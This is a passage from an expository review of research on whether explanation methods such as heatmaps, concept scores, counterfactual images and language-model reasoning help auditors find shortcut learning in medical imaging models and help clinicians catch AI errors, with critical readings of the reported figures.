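Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with three sets of images: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For the hand X-rays that class was "pre-puberty", so a network could learn that a tag meant the child had not reached puberty.

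The researchers then checked that the network had really learned this. For a signal planted in class $c$, they defined a spurious score:

$$\text{score}=P\bigl(f(x\text{ with the signal})=c\;\big|\;f(x)\neq c\bigr).$$

If pasting the tag onto 100 films of other age groups makes the network predict "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model defective if it scored above 0.85 for at least one signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They therefore knew which models were defective before looking at any explanation.

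They made heatmaps with four methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. They compared the maps in three ways:

- **Known signal:** how closely the defective model's map of a tagged film resembles an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how closely the two models' maps of an *untagged* film resemble each other. A high value means the maps would not alert a developer who had only untagged films.
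- **False alarm:** how closely the two models' maps of a tagged film resemble each other. A high value means the map would make a sound model look defective.

The researchers treat similarities of 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

| Signal and measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
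|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present, but none highlighted the blur. Guided backpropagation seems best at finding a known tag, but it also produced the most false alarms. Its maps barely change when the network's weights change, which would explain why it scores high on all three tag measures.

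The false alarms are the most damaging result. Adding a tag hardly ever made the normal models change their answer to "pre-puberty", yet their maps of tagged films had a similarity of 0.46–0.61 to the ideal map that highlights only the tag. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own scale, the defective model's maps were only weakly similar to the normal model's for three of the four methods. This difference would not help a developer who has no normal model for comparison. It may not even come from the defect, since the tables don't show how similar the maps of two normal models are.

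A developer who audits real data may also see films that contain the signal. If a share $q$ of the films contain it, a random sample of $n$ heatmaps will include at least one such film with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. A sample of 100 heatmaps will almost certainly include a tag that appears on 10% of films, but has about a 10% chance of including one that appears on 0.1%. When the tag is common and visible, the developer's main difficulty is telling a real warning from a false one.

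### Concepts and training examples

The study also tested a concept-based method called TCAV. The developer collects images that show a concept, such as a wrist, and trains a linear classifier to tell the network's internal activity on these images from its activity on others. The classifier's weights give a direction $v_C$ for the concept. TCAV then measures how the score $h_k$ for class $k$ responds to a small step in that direction from the activity $a(x)$ of an image:

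$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C.$$

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the finger joints, forearm bones and wrist as concepts. When the researchers added the tag or the stripe to these concepts, TCAV detected that the defective model relied on it, but it did poorly with the blur even when that was added. With only the anatomical concepts, they could not statistically distinguish the defective model's results from the normal model's. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did, but a developer has to think of adding the tag before TCAV can detect that the model relies on it.

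Another method, ACE, is meant to remove this requirement by cutting images into segments and using those as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

A third type of explanation ranks the training images by how much each one influenced a particular output. A developer can find the shortcut this way only if she picks a tagged film and notices that the most influential training images also have tags. A common quality measure for these rankings is the share of top images that belong to the same class as the test image. This measure can give false confidence, because it improved for the defective models.

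### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some of the participants about possible spurious signals and gave the others no warning. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
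|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led participants to reject the defective model conclusively unless they had been warned. Even then, only TCAV did, and only for signals that people can see.

I read the first of these results a little less pessimistically than the researchers do. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the defective one a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. At a hospital, a 3 might be enough to delay a release and prompt a closer look, even though it is not a rejection. The medians are also erratic, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the defective model above the normal one.

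The study provides little evidence about professional auditors. Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the subject. The task involved dogs, so it didn't require a radiologist's knowledge of which features are irrelevant.

### Signals that people cannot see

Adebayo and colleagues class the tag and the stripe as visible signals and the blur as a non-visible one. Medical images can also contain signals that even experts cannot find. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

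The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Performance changed little when the researchers cut off the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, or when they removed any one square of a three-by-three grid. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The networks still did well after a filter had removed so much of the picture that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray.

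Gichoya and colleagues found the heatmaps "non-contributory". Hiding the regions they highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above, so the rest of the image also contained information about race. A heatmap can only show locations, and this information is spread across the image. Even if a map marked one region, a radiologist looking there would see ordinary anatomy.

Other researchers doubt that the signal is race itself. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied heart ultrasound videos. Its models predicted race less accurately and did not work well at other institutions, which suggests that networks predict race through known differences between the groups of patients. In the X-ray study, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75, which is consistent with this explanation. But even if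 a network was using such differences, a developer who relied on heatmaps could still miss them, since they can be just as hard to see.

The problem extends beyond images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A ranking of such a model's most important features could list only pulse and blood pressure, which would look reasonable to doctors, without showing that the model had inferred race or ethnicity.

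Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic models use their ability to recognise race and so treat patients differently, but their experiments don't test this. A network can represent a patient's race or sex without basing its diagnosis on it.

### A statistical audit of heatmaps

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method for invisible signals, called OSCAR, that replaces the inspection of single heatmaps with a statistical test. To check whether a model that detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) relies on the patient's sex, an auditor compares three networks:

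- the **test model**, which the auditor wants to check;
- a **baseline model**, trained for the same diagnosis on data in which effusion is equally common in men and women;
- a **sex model**, trained to predict the patient's sex.

The auditor makes heatmaps for all three on the same test films, divides each map into regions, and ranks the regions by average importance. The median rank of each region over all the films gives one profile per network. The auditor then uses regression to remove from the test model's profile, and from the sex model's, whatever the baseline profile can predict. The result is the correlation between the remainders $e_{\text{test}}$ and $e_{\text{sex}}$:

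$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}(e_{\text{test}},\,e_{\text{sex}}).$$

A high value means that where the test model departs from the baseline, it favours the regions that identify sex.

The researchers tried this on a heavily biased model. Its 10,000 training films included 4,975 of women with effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without effusion and 25 of men with it. The correlation was 0.90–0.92 for one network design and 0.76–0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added more films of the two rare combinations. A similar test on brain scans, with Alzheimer's disease in place of effusion, gave a correlation of 0.89.

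The method's significance test deserves some caution because it underestimates how often such a correlation would arise by chance. It estimates this by shuffling the regions at random, which treats them as independent. But Grad-CAM, the study's default heatmap method, stretches a coarse grid over the image, so neighbouring regions get similar values.

OSCAR is a real advance over looking for tags because the auditor does not need to know what the signal looks like. But she still has to name sex as the suspected source of bias, have every patient's sex on record, and have enough balanced data to train the baseline. With the same records, she could see that something is wrong without a heatmap, by comparing accuracy between groups. On a test set balanced by sex, the biased model was right for about 66% of films on average but only 26% in the worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis.

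OSCAR adds a map of where the shortcut lies. On photographs of faces, where a model relied on gender to predict hair colour, the map highlighted the lower face. Reducing the weight of such regions raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. On the chest X-rays, the signal was diffuse, and the same adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% in one design but lowered it from 35% to 33% in the other.

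Achara and colleagues also measured how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from each network's internal features. For the first X-ray design, the AUC was 0.92 with the biased model and 0.91 with the balanced one, even though the balanced model had much better worst-group performance. So finding that a network represents sex is poor evidence that it relies on sex.

### Changing the suspect and counting the altered outputs

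Counterfactual images test more directly what a model relies on. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that redraws a patient's X-ray with one variable changed, such as the view. Hospitals take some chest X-rays from behind, with the patient standing, and others from the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand. People with a severe effusion are less mobile, so a model may learn to use the view as a sign of effusion.

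The researchers trained ten effusion models on data with increasingly strong links between view and diagnosis. They then redrew the test films from the other view and counted how often each model's answer changed. The share of changed answers rose from 11% for the unbiased model to 47% for the most biased one. The models' AUC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an auditor looking only at accuracy could have missed the shortcut.

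A single change rate is hard to interpret because the generator may accidentally alter the effusion when it changes the view. A separate classifier agreed with the patient's original effusion status on 73% of films after the generator changed the view, and on 83% after it changed the age. The steady rise across the ten models is better evidence because generator errors alone would not produce it.

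Xing and colleagues also added redrawn films to the biased training data. Under the strongest bias, this cut the change rate to 0.115, compared with 0.593 without the added films. The untreated rate is higher than the 47% in the first experiment, so the two experiments' figures are best not compared directly. Neither duplicating films of the rare combinations nor standard changes such as cropping and rotation kept the rate near its unbiased level. But a network trained on a generator's pictures may only learn to ignore that generator's edits, so better accuracy on real films with the usual link reversed would be stronger evidence of a repair.

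As with OSCAR, someone has to name the suspected factor, and it has to be recorded for the training images. The generator also depends on assumptions about what causes what.

### Repairing a shortcut that has a name

Once a suspect has a name and labels, developers can often repair the model without any explanation. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several remedies, again using effusion and sex. In the training data, 95% of the films followed the planted link between the two. They tested each model on the standard test films, on a balanced set, and on a set with the link reversed. AUC is in percent:

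| Training method | Standard | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 79 | 79 | 46 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 88 | 84 |
| Rebalancing and separated features | 88 | 88 | 85 |

Without a remedy, the model did slightly worse than guessing when the link was reversed. Rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often, recovered nearly all the lost performance. The last method also splits the network's internal features into one set for the diagnosis and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them.

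The separation made more difference on scans of the retina, where the researchers had added a noise pattern as the shortcut. With the link reversed, the AUC was 74 without a remedy, 90 with rebalancing, and 98 with both rebalancing and separation. On the standard scans, which had no added noise, all three scored 99, so the ordinary test did not reveal the problem.

All of these remedies need a label for the shortcut on every training image. They are useful once someone has discovered the shortcut, or when hospitals already record the variable, but they cannot find shortcuts that nobody has recorded.

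### What an auditor must know in advance

| Method | What the auditor must supply | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, singly or in clusters | A sample that contains the signal | Places to investigate, including false alarms |
| TCAV | Example images of each concept | Whether the model responds to those concepts |
| OSCAR | Labels for the suspect and balanced data | How closely the model's heatmaps match the suspect's |
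| Counterfactual films | Labels for the suspect | How many outputs change |
| Subgroup accuracy | A group label for each test patient | Which groups have more errors |
| External validation | Labelled films from elsewhere | Whether accuracy falls, but not why |

Only heatmaps and external validation can reveal a flaw that nobody suspected. Unlike heatmaps, external validation doesn't depend on someone noticing a strange pattern, but it misses shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. The networks that recognised race did so across hospitals, so a diagnostic model that used race as a shortcut could pass an external test if race and the diagnosis were similarly linked at the new hospital.

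Some methods can only test a variable that someone already suspects, but a hospital can at least run the same audit on every variable it records, including sex, age, view and scanner. Comparing accuracy across subgroups takes the least work, but the groups soon become small when variables are combined. Two sexes, four age bands, three racial groups and five scanners make 120 combinations. With 12,000 test patients, each combination has 100 on average, of whom ten are ill if one patient in ten has the disease. If the model detects six of those ten, its true detection rate for that group could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A counterfactual test doesn't need confirmed diagnoses, so it can use many more films.

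### Explanations as evidence of fairness

Researchers often claim that explanations make AI fairer. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) sorted such claims from 175 articles into seven types, including claims that explanations let people report on a model's fairness, trace unfairness to its source or reduce it. They found that many of the claims were vague, lacked a clear ethical basis or overstated what the methods can do.

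Part of the trouble is that "fair" has several meanings. One formal definition says that a model should detect a disease equally often in two groups:

$$P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,\,A=a)=P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,\,A=b).$$

Here $y$ is the true diagnosis, $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $A$ is the patient's group. A model that detects 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 70 of 100 in the other fails this test. Deck and colleagues point out that the rates alone can show whether a model meets a formal criterion, so nobody needs an explanation to see this failure.

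An explanation could even suggest the wrong answer. If the developer never gave this model the patients' race, a ranking of its inputs will not include race, even though the model misses three times as many cancers in the second group. Another model might use race as an input and detect cancer equally often in both groups. Deck and colleagues quote earlier critics who suspect that explanations can at best help developers build "colourblind" models, which do not take race or sex as an input. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that such models are possible in medical imaging, because information about race is so difficult to isolate. They recommend auditing performance by race, sex and age.

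*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that a post hoc method with access only to a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. Deck and colleagues also found concern in the literature that a company could choose a misleading explanation to hide unfairness.

Explanations are more useful for finding out why a gap exists. In the skin-lesion audit, they suggested that dark surrounding skin made some classifiers more likely to label a lesion malignant, which error rates alone would not have shown. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) accepts that explanations can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, but argues that they cannot address other parts of fairness at all, such as who framed the problem and where the data came from. Comparing error rates doesn't settle those questions either.

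### An experiment with professional auditors

A blinded trial could measure how often explanations reveal unsuspected defects. Researchers would prepare a set of chest X-ray models, some sound and some with a planted defect, and use a spurious score to confirm which were which. The defects should include a visible tag, a faint noise pattern and a link with the patient's sex. Teams of radiologists and developers who audit models for a living would then examine the models without knowing whether a given one had a defect or what kind to expect.

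Every team would get the same number of hours, the training data, an image editor, and the model's results by subgroup and at another hospital. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also get explanations. A team would succeed only if it named the defect and confirmed it with an edit or a new test. The researchers would also count how often teams reported a defect in a sound model, because otherwise a method that makes every tag look suspicious would seem to do well.

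The trial would not have to be very large. If teams found 30% of the defects without explanations and 60% with them, about 42 independent audits of defective models in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller benefit would take more audits.

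## Do explanations help clinicians catch the system's errors?

A clinician has a few minutes to accept or reject one output for one patient, while an auditor can study a model for weeks with thousands of images. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help clinicians, but many of these experiments compared the wrong things.

### The comparison that isolates the explanation

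To measure what a heatmap adds, researchers have to compare radiologists' accuracy when they see an AI's answer with a heatmap to their accuracy when they see the same answer alone, because the answer alone might produce the whole gain. They also have to score cases where the AI is right separately from cases where it is wrong. An explanation that only makes radiologists follow the AI more often will improve their diagnoses when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

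With invented numbers, the share of cases that radiologists diagnose correctly might look like this:

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 92% | 96% |
| AI is wrong | 50% | 30% |

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the explanation raises overall accuracy from 87.8% to 89.4%. In a study that reported only this total, the explanation would look like a success, although radiologists now catch 30 of every 100 AI errors instead of 50. At a second hospital, where the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, the same explanation lowers accuracy from 79.4% to 76.2%. As with overrides, the net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. With these numbers, the explanation lowers overall accuracy when the AI is wrong in more than one case in six.

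The example also shows that higher trust is not a success in itself. If every diagnosis is a yes or a no, these radiologists follow the AI at the first hospital in 87.8% of cases without the explanation and 93.4% with it, so a survey would probably find that they trust it more. But the gap between how often they follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones shrinks from 42 percentage points to 26. That gap is a better measure of whether they trust the AI when they should.

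Some published studies lack one or both comparisons. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists judged 912 images first without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Seeing each image a second time may explain part of the gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept any advice would have done well. The researchers acknowledge that the results might have differed if some of the advice had been wrong.

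### What 51 studies measured

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The studies had 861 participants in total, although the 118 people in the largest one were not medical experts. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) had ten participants or fewer. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. They sorted the results by outcome, counting only studies that measured the outcome explicitly:

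| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means that explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs, which is the purpose regulators and safety engineers usually have in mind. Only six studies tested whether they do, and their results conflict.

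The row for diagnostic decisions overstates the case for explanations, though its results look much better. In one experiment that the reviewers cite as positive, neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with an AI and heatmaps, but they reached 87.7% with the AI's answer alone.

Clinicians' own reports are a poor substitute for measuring what they do. One of the eight better studies tested whether 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output, and they often understood less than they thought. In a smaller study, six clinicians saw two kinds of explanation that critics of heatmaps tend to recommend: scores for named features and similar examples from a prototype model. These explanations made the clinicians more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

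In one of the two negative safety results, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, whatever form the explanation took, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions. This is worrying, but the review gives no figure for clinicians who saw the prediction alone, so the explanations may not have caused the compliance.

### How far wrong advice pulls clinicians

Automation bias can be very strong even without an explanation. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The researchers recorded how often the radiologists assigned the correct category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks:

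| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that expertise alone is not enough protection, but they do not show how large the effect is in practice, because the error rate was far higher than that of software in clinical use and no patient depended on the readings.

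An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If software shows a heatmap only when it flags a possible cancer, the reader gets no explanation to question when it misses one.

Training does not reliably prevent the problem either. Researchers randomly gave 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI either unaltered language-model advice or advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians given the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. The course may still have reduced the effect, but the study had no untrained physicians for comparison. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an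 AI or to a human expert, so the problem is not specific to AI.

Clinicians can also trust an AI too little. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez notes that nobody measured why the physicians failed to benefit. An explanation that led them to accept more of GPT-4's correct answers would have been useful, so raising trust is sometimes the right aim, as long as it rises more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

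Trust can also fall for good reason while the bias persists. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a poor model that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. The 94 participants were students and radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each judged three examinations, first unaided, then with a heatmap and finally with the model's answer and confidence level.

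When the model was right, average accuracy stayed at 49.2% with the heatmap and rose to 62.6% with the model's answer. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% with the heatmap and to 57.5% with the answer. The heatmap significantly reduced accuracy on examinations that showed an injury or disease. Average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 among both students and radiographers, which was a sensible reaction to this model.

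Scoring right and wrong outputs separately is a rare strength of this experiment, but its conditions were poor. Many participants used their phones, and their unaided accuracy was only about 52% on a yes-or-no question.

### An obvious heatmap that did not help

The best test of whether a heatmap can expose a biased model is a randomised experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant saw written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

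The first two cases came without AI and gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. The next six came with an AI's predictions. For three of these the researchers used a standard model, and for the other three a model that they had deliberately biased. One biased model, as Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, recount, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

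| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, but this effect was not statistically significant. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps might have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Even with a recovery of 2.3 points, clinicians who saw a biased model with a heatmap did much worse than clinicians who saw no AI.

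The result is striking because the researchers had made the task easy. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. The maps were meant to be faithful and to look different from those of a sound model. A successful override also requires clinicians to notice the difference and act on it, and the failure probably occurred at one of those steps. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

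These clinicians were not radiologists, who might have recognised at once that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with radiologists, which they left out of their main count because people had designed its explanations by hand. The 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical features made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In a separate eye-tracking study, physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which may be one reason explanations did not help.

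A better objection is that each clinician saw only three biased predictions. Over several months, a doctor might notice that the software diagnoses every elderly patient with pneumonia, and a heatmap might help her work out why. None of the 51 studies in the review followed clinicians for long enough to test this.

### Small gains for specialists

In the neurosurgeon experiment, 35 surgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. The heatmap added 0.8 percentage points to their accuracy, or about seven of the 875 readings, which was not statistically significant. When a heatmap led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

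More detail can even be harmful. In another of the better studies, 28 clinicians saw increasingly elaborate explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions, from a simple confidence score to maps of the tumour's location with further confidence figures. The more elaborate explanations were harder to understand and did not affect trust, and clinicians diagnosed less accurately with them than with the simplest version.

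Evidence from real hospitals is scarce. Ud Din and colleagues found four studies in which clinicians used explanations while caring for patients. In one, 45 physicians in an emergency department saw an AI's reading of chest X-rays with Grad-CAM heatmaps during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but according to the review the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They received the reading and the heatmap together, so this disappointing result applies to the whole system and is weak evidence about the heatmap alone. Another of the four, on narrowing of the neck arteries, reported that doctors at three centres became significantly more accurate.

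The most encouraging result for specialists comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. In the first phase they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the second they saw the same images and diagnoses with an explanation that named and located features dermatologists look for. Average accuracy, weighting melanomas and moles equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant but equals less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

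Unlike many others, this study compared AI with explanations to AI without them. But the explanations always came second, so some of the gain may come from practice or from seeing the images again. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the images they have seen, which makes memory a less likely cause but does not rule out practice. The gain was also not significant among the 25 dermatologists tested with a dedicated eye-tracking device, perhaps because the group was small.

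With explanations, dermatologists agreed with the AI in 658 of the 753 readings for which the team analysed eye movements, compared with 644 without explanations. Because these figures combine right and wrong AI diagnoses, the small rise could mean that dermatologists accepted more correct diagnoses, more wrong ones or some of each.

An earlier study by the same group found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence but did not improve their accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suggest that the newer system did better partly because it showed only its highest-confidence explanation instead of every feature it had detected.

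### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

The largest reported benefit comes from written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The first group worked without AI. The second received a short answer from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and the fourth received step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

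Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The 7.2-point difference is the relevant one for explanations, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

The groups in this comparison also received different diagnoses, not just different explanations, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers. It was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the short answer, a difference of one case in 20. A radiologist who accepted every GPT-4 diagnosis without reading the reasoning would therefore have scored five percentage points higher in the step-by-step group.

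Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways, with conflicting results. Step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, a difference that was not significant. As they point out, this restriction removes the cases in which the format made the biggest difference, but those are also the cases in which a better diagnosis could be mistaken for a better explanation.

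The researchers think step-by-step reasoning works by helping radiologists judge when to accept the AI's diagnosis and when to reject it. They measured how often each group's diagnoses matched GPT-4's. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct:

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed correct diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
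|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses much more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the short answer. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed GPT-4 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short answer. If the reasoning helped them beyond the change in GPT-4's answers, it seems to have done so by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses more often, not by helping them detect errors. The evidence on errors is limited because GPT-4 got only four cases wrong in the step-by-step format.

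GPT-4 is an old model by late 2026. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes on such cases and explain those it did make more fluently, so radiologists might follow its errors at a different rate. Even if an explanation does not reflect how the model reached its answer, a radiologist can check it against the images, as she would a colleague's argument.

### Can software read the heatmap instead?

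If clinicians do not notice suspicious heatmaps, a program might detect them and issue a warning. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026). They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on films from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each possible finding on each film. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

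To judge a heatmap automatically, the researchers calculated how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}.$$

If the chest fills 60% of the film and receives 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. A value of 1 means the map is no more concentrated on the chest than if the attribution were spread evenly across the film.

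They compared this with two signs of the network's confidence: how far its score lay from the threshold for reporting a finding, and whether that score stayed the same when they flipped the film left to right. They used some of the NIH films to combine these signs into an error detector, then added $E$ and measured the improvement in AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The results ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For the convolutional network's reported findings in Hanoi, adding the heatmap lowered the AUC by 0.023.

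The heatmap made the error detector worse in Hanoi because the detector had learned a pattern at NIH that was reversed there. At the same level of confidence, heatmaps that concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

The mix of findings probably accounts for much of the reversal. Imagine two findings at two hospitals, with these invented shares of false alarms:

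| Finding | Typical heatmap | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Concentrated on the chest | 70% | 30% |
| Thickened lung lining | More spread out | 50% | 60% |

A concentrated map is a bad sign at the first hospital and a good sign at the second because it usually means that the network has reported an enlarged heart. Among patients with the same reported finding, the map may be no guide at all. The real data look much like this. When the researchers considered one finding at a time, the typical AUC for $E$ alone was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to guessing. With all findings pooled, it was 0.48 at NIH and 0.62 in Hanoi.

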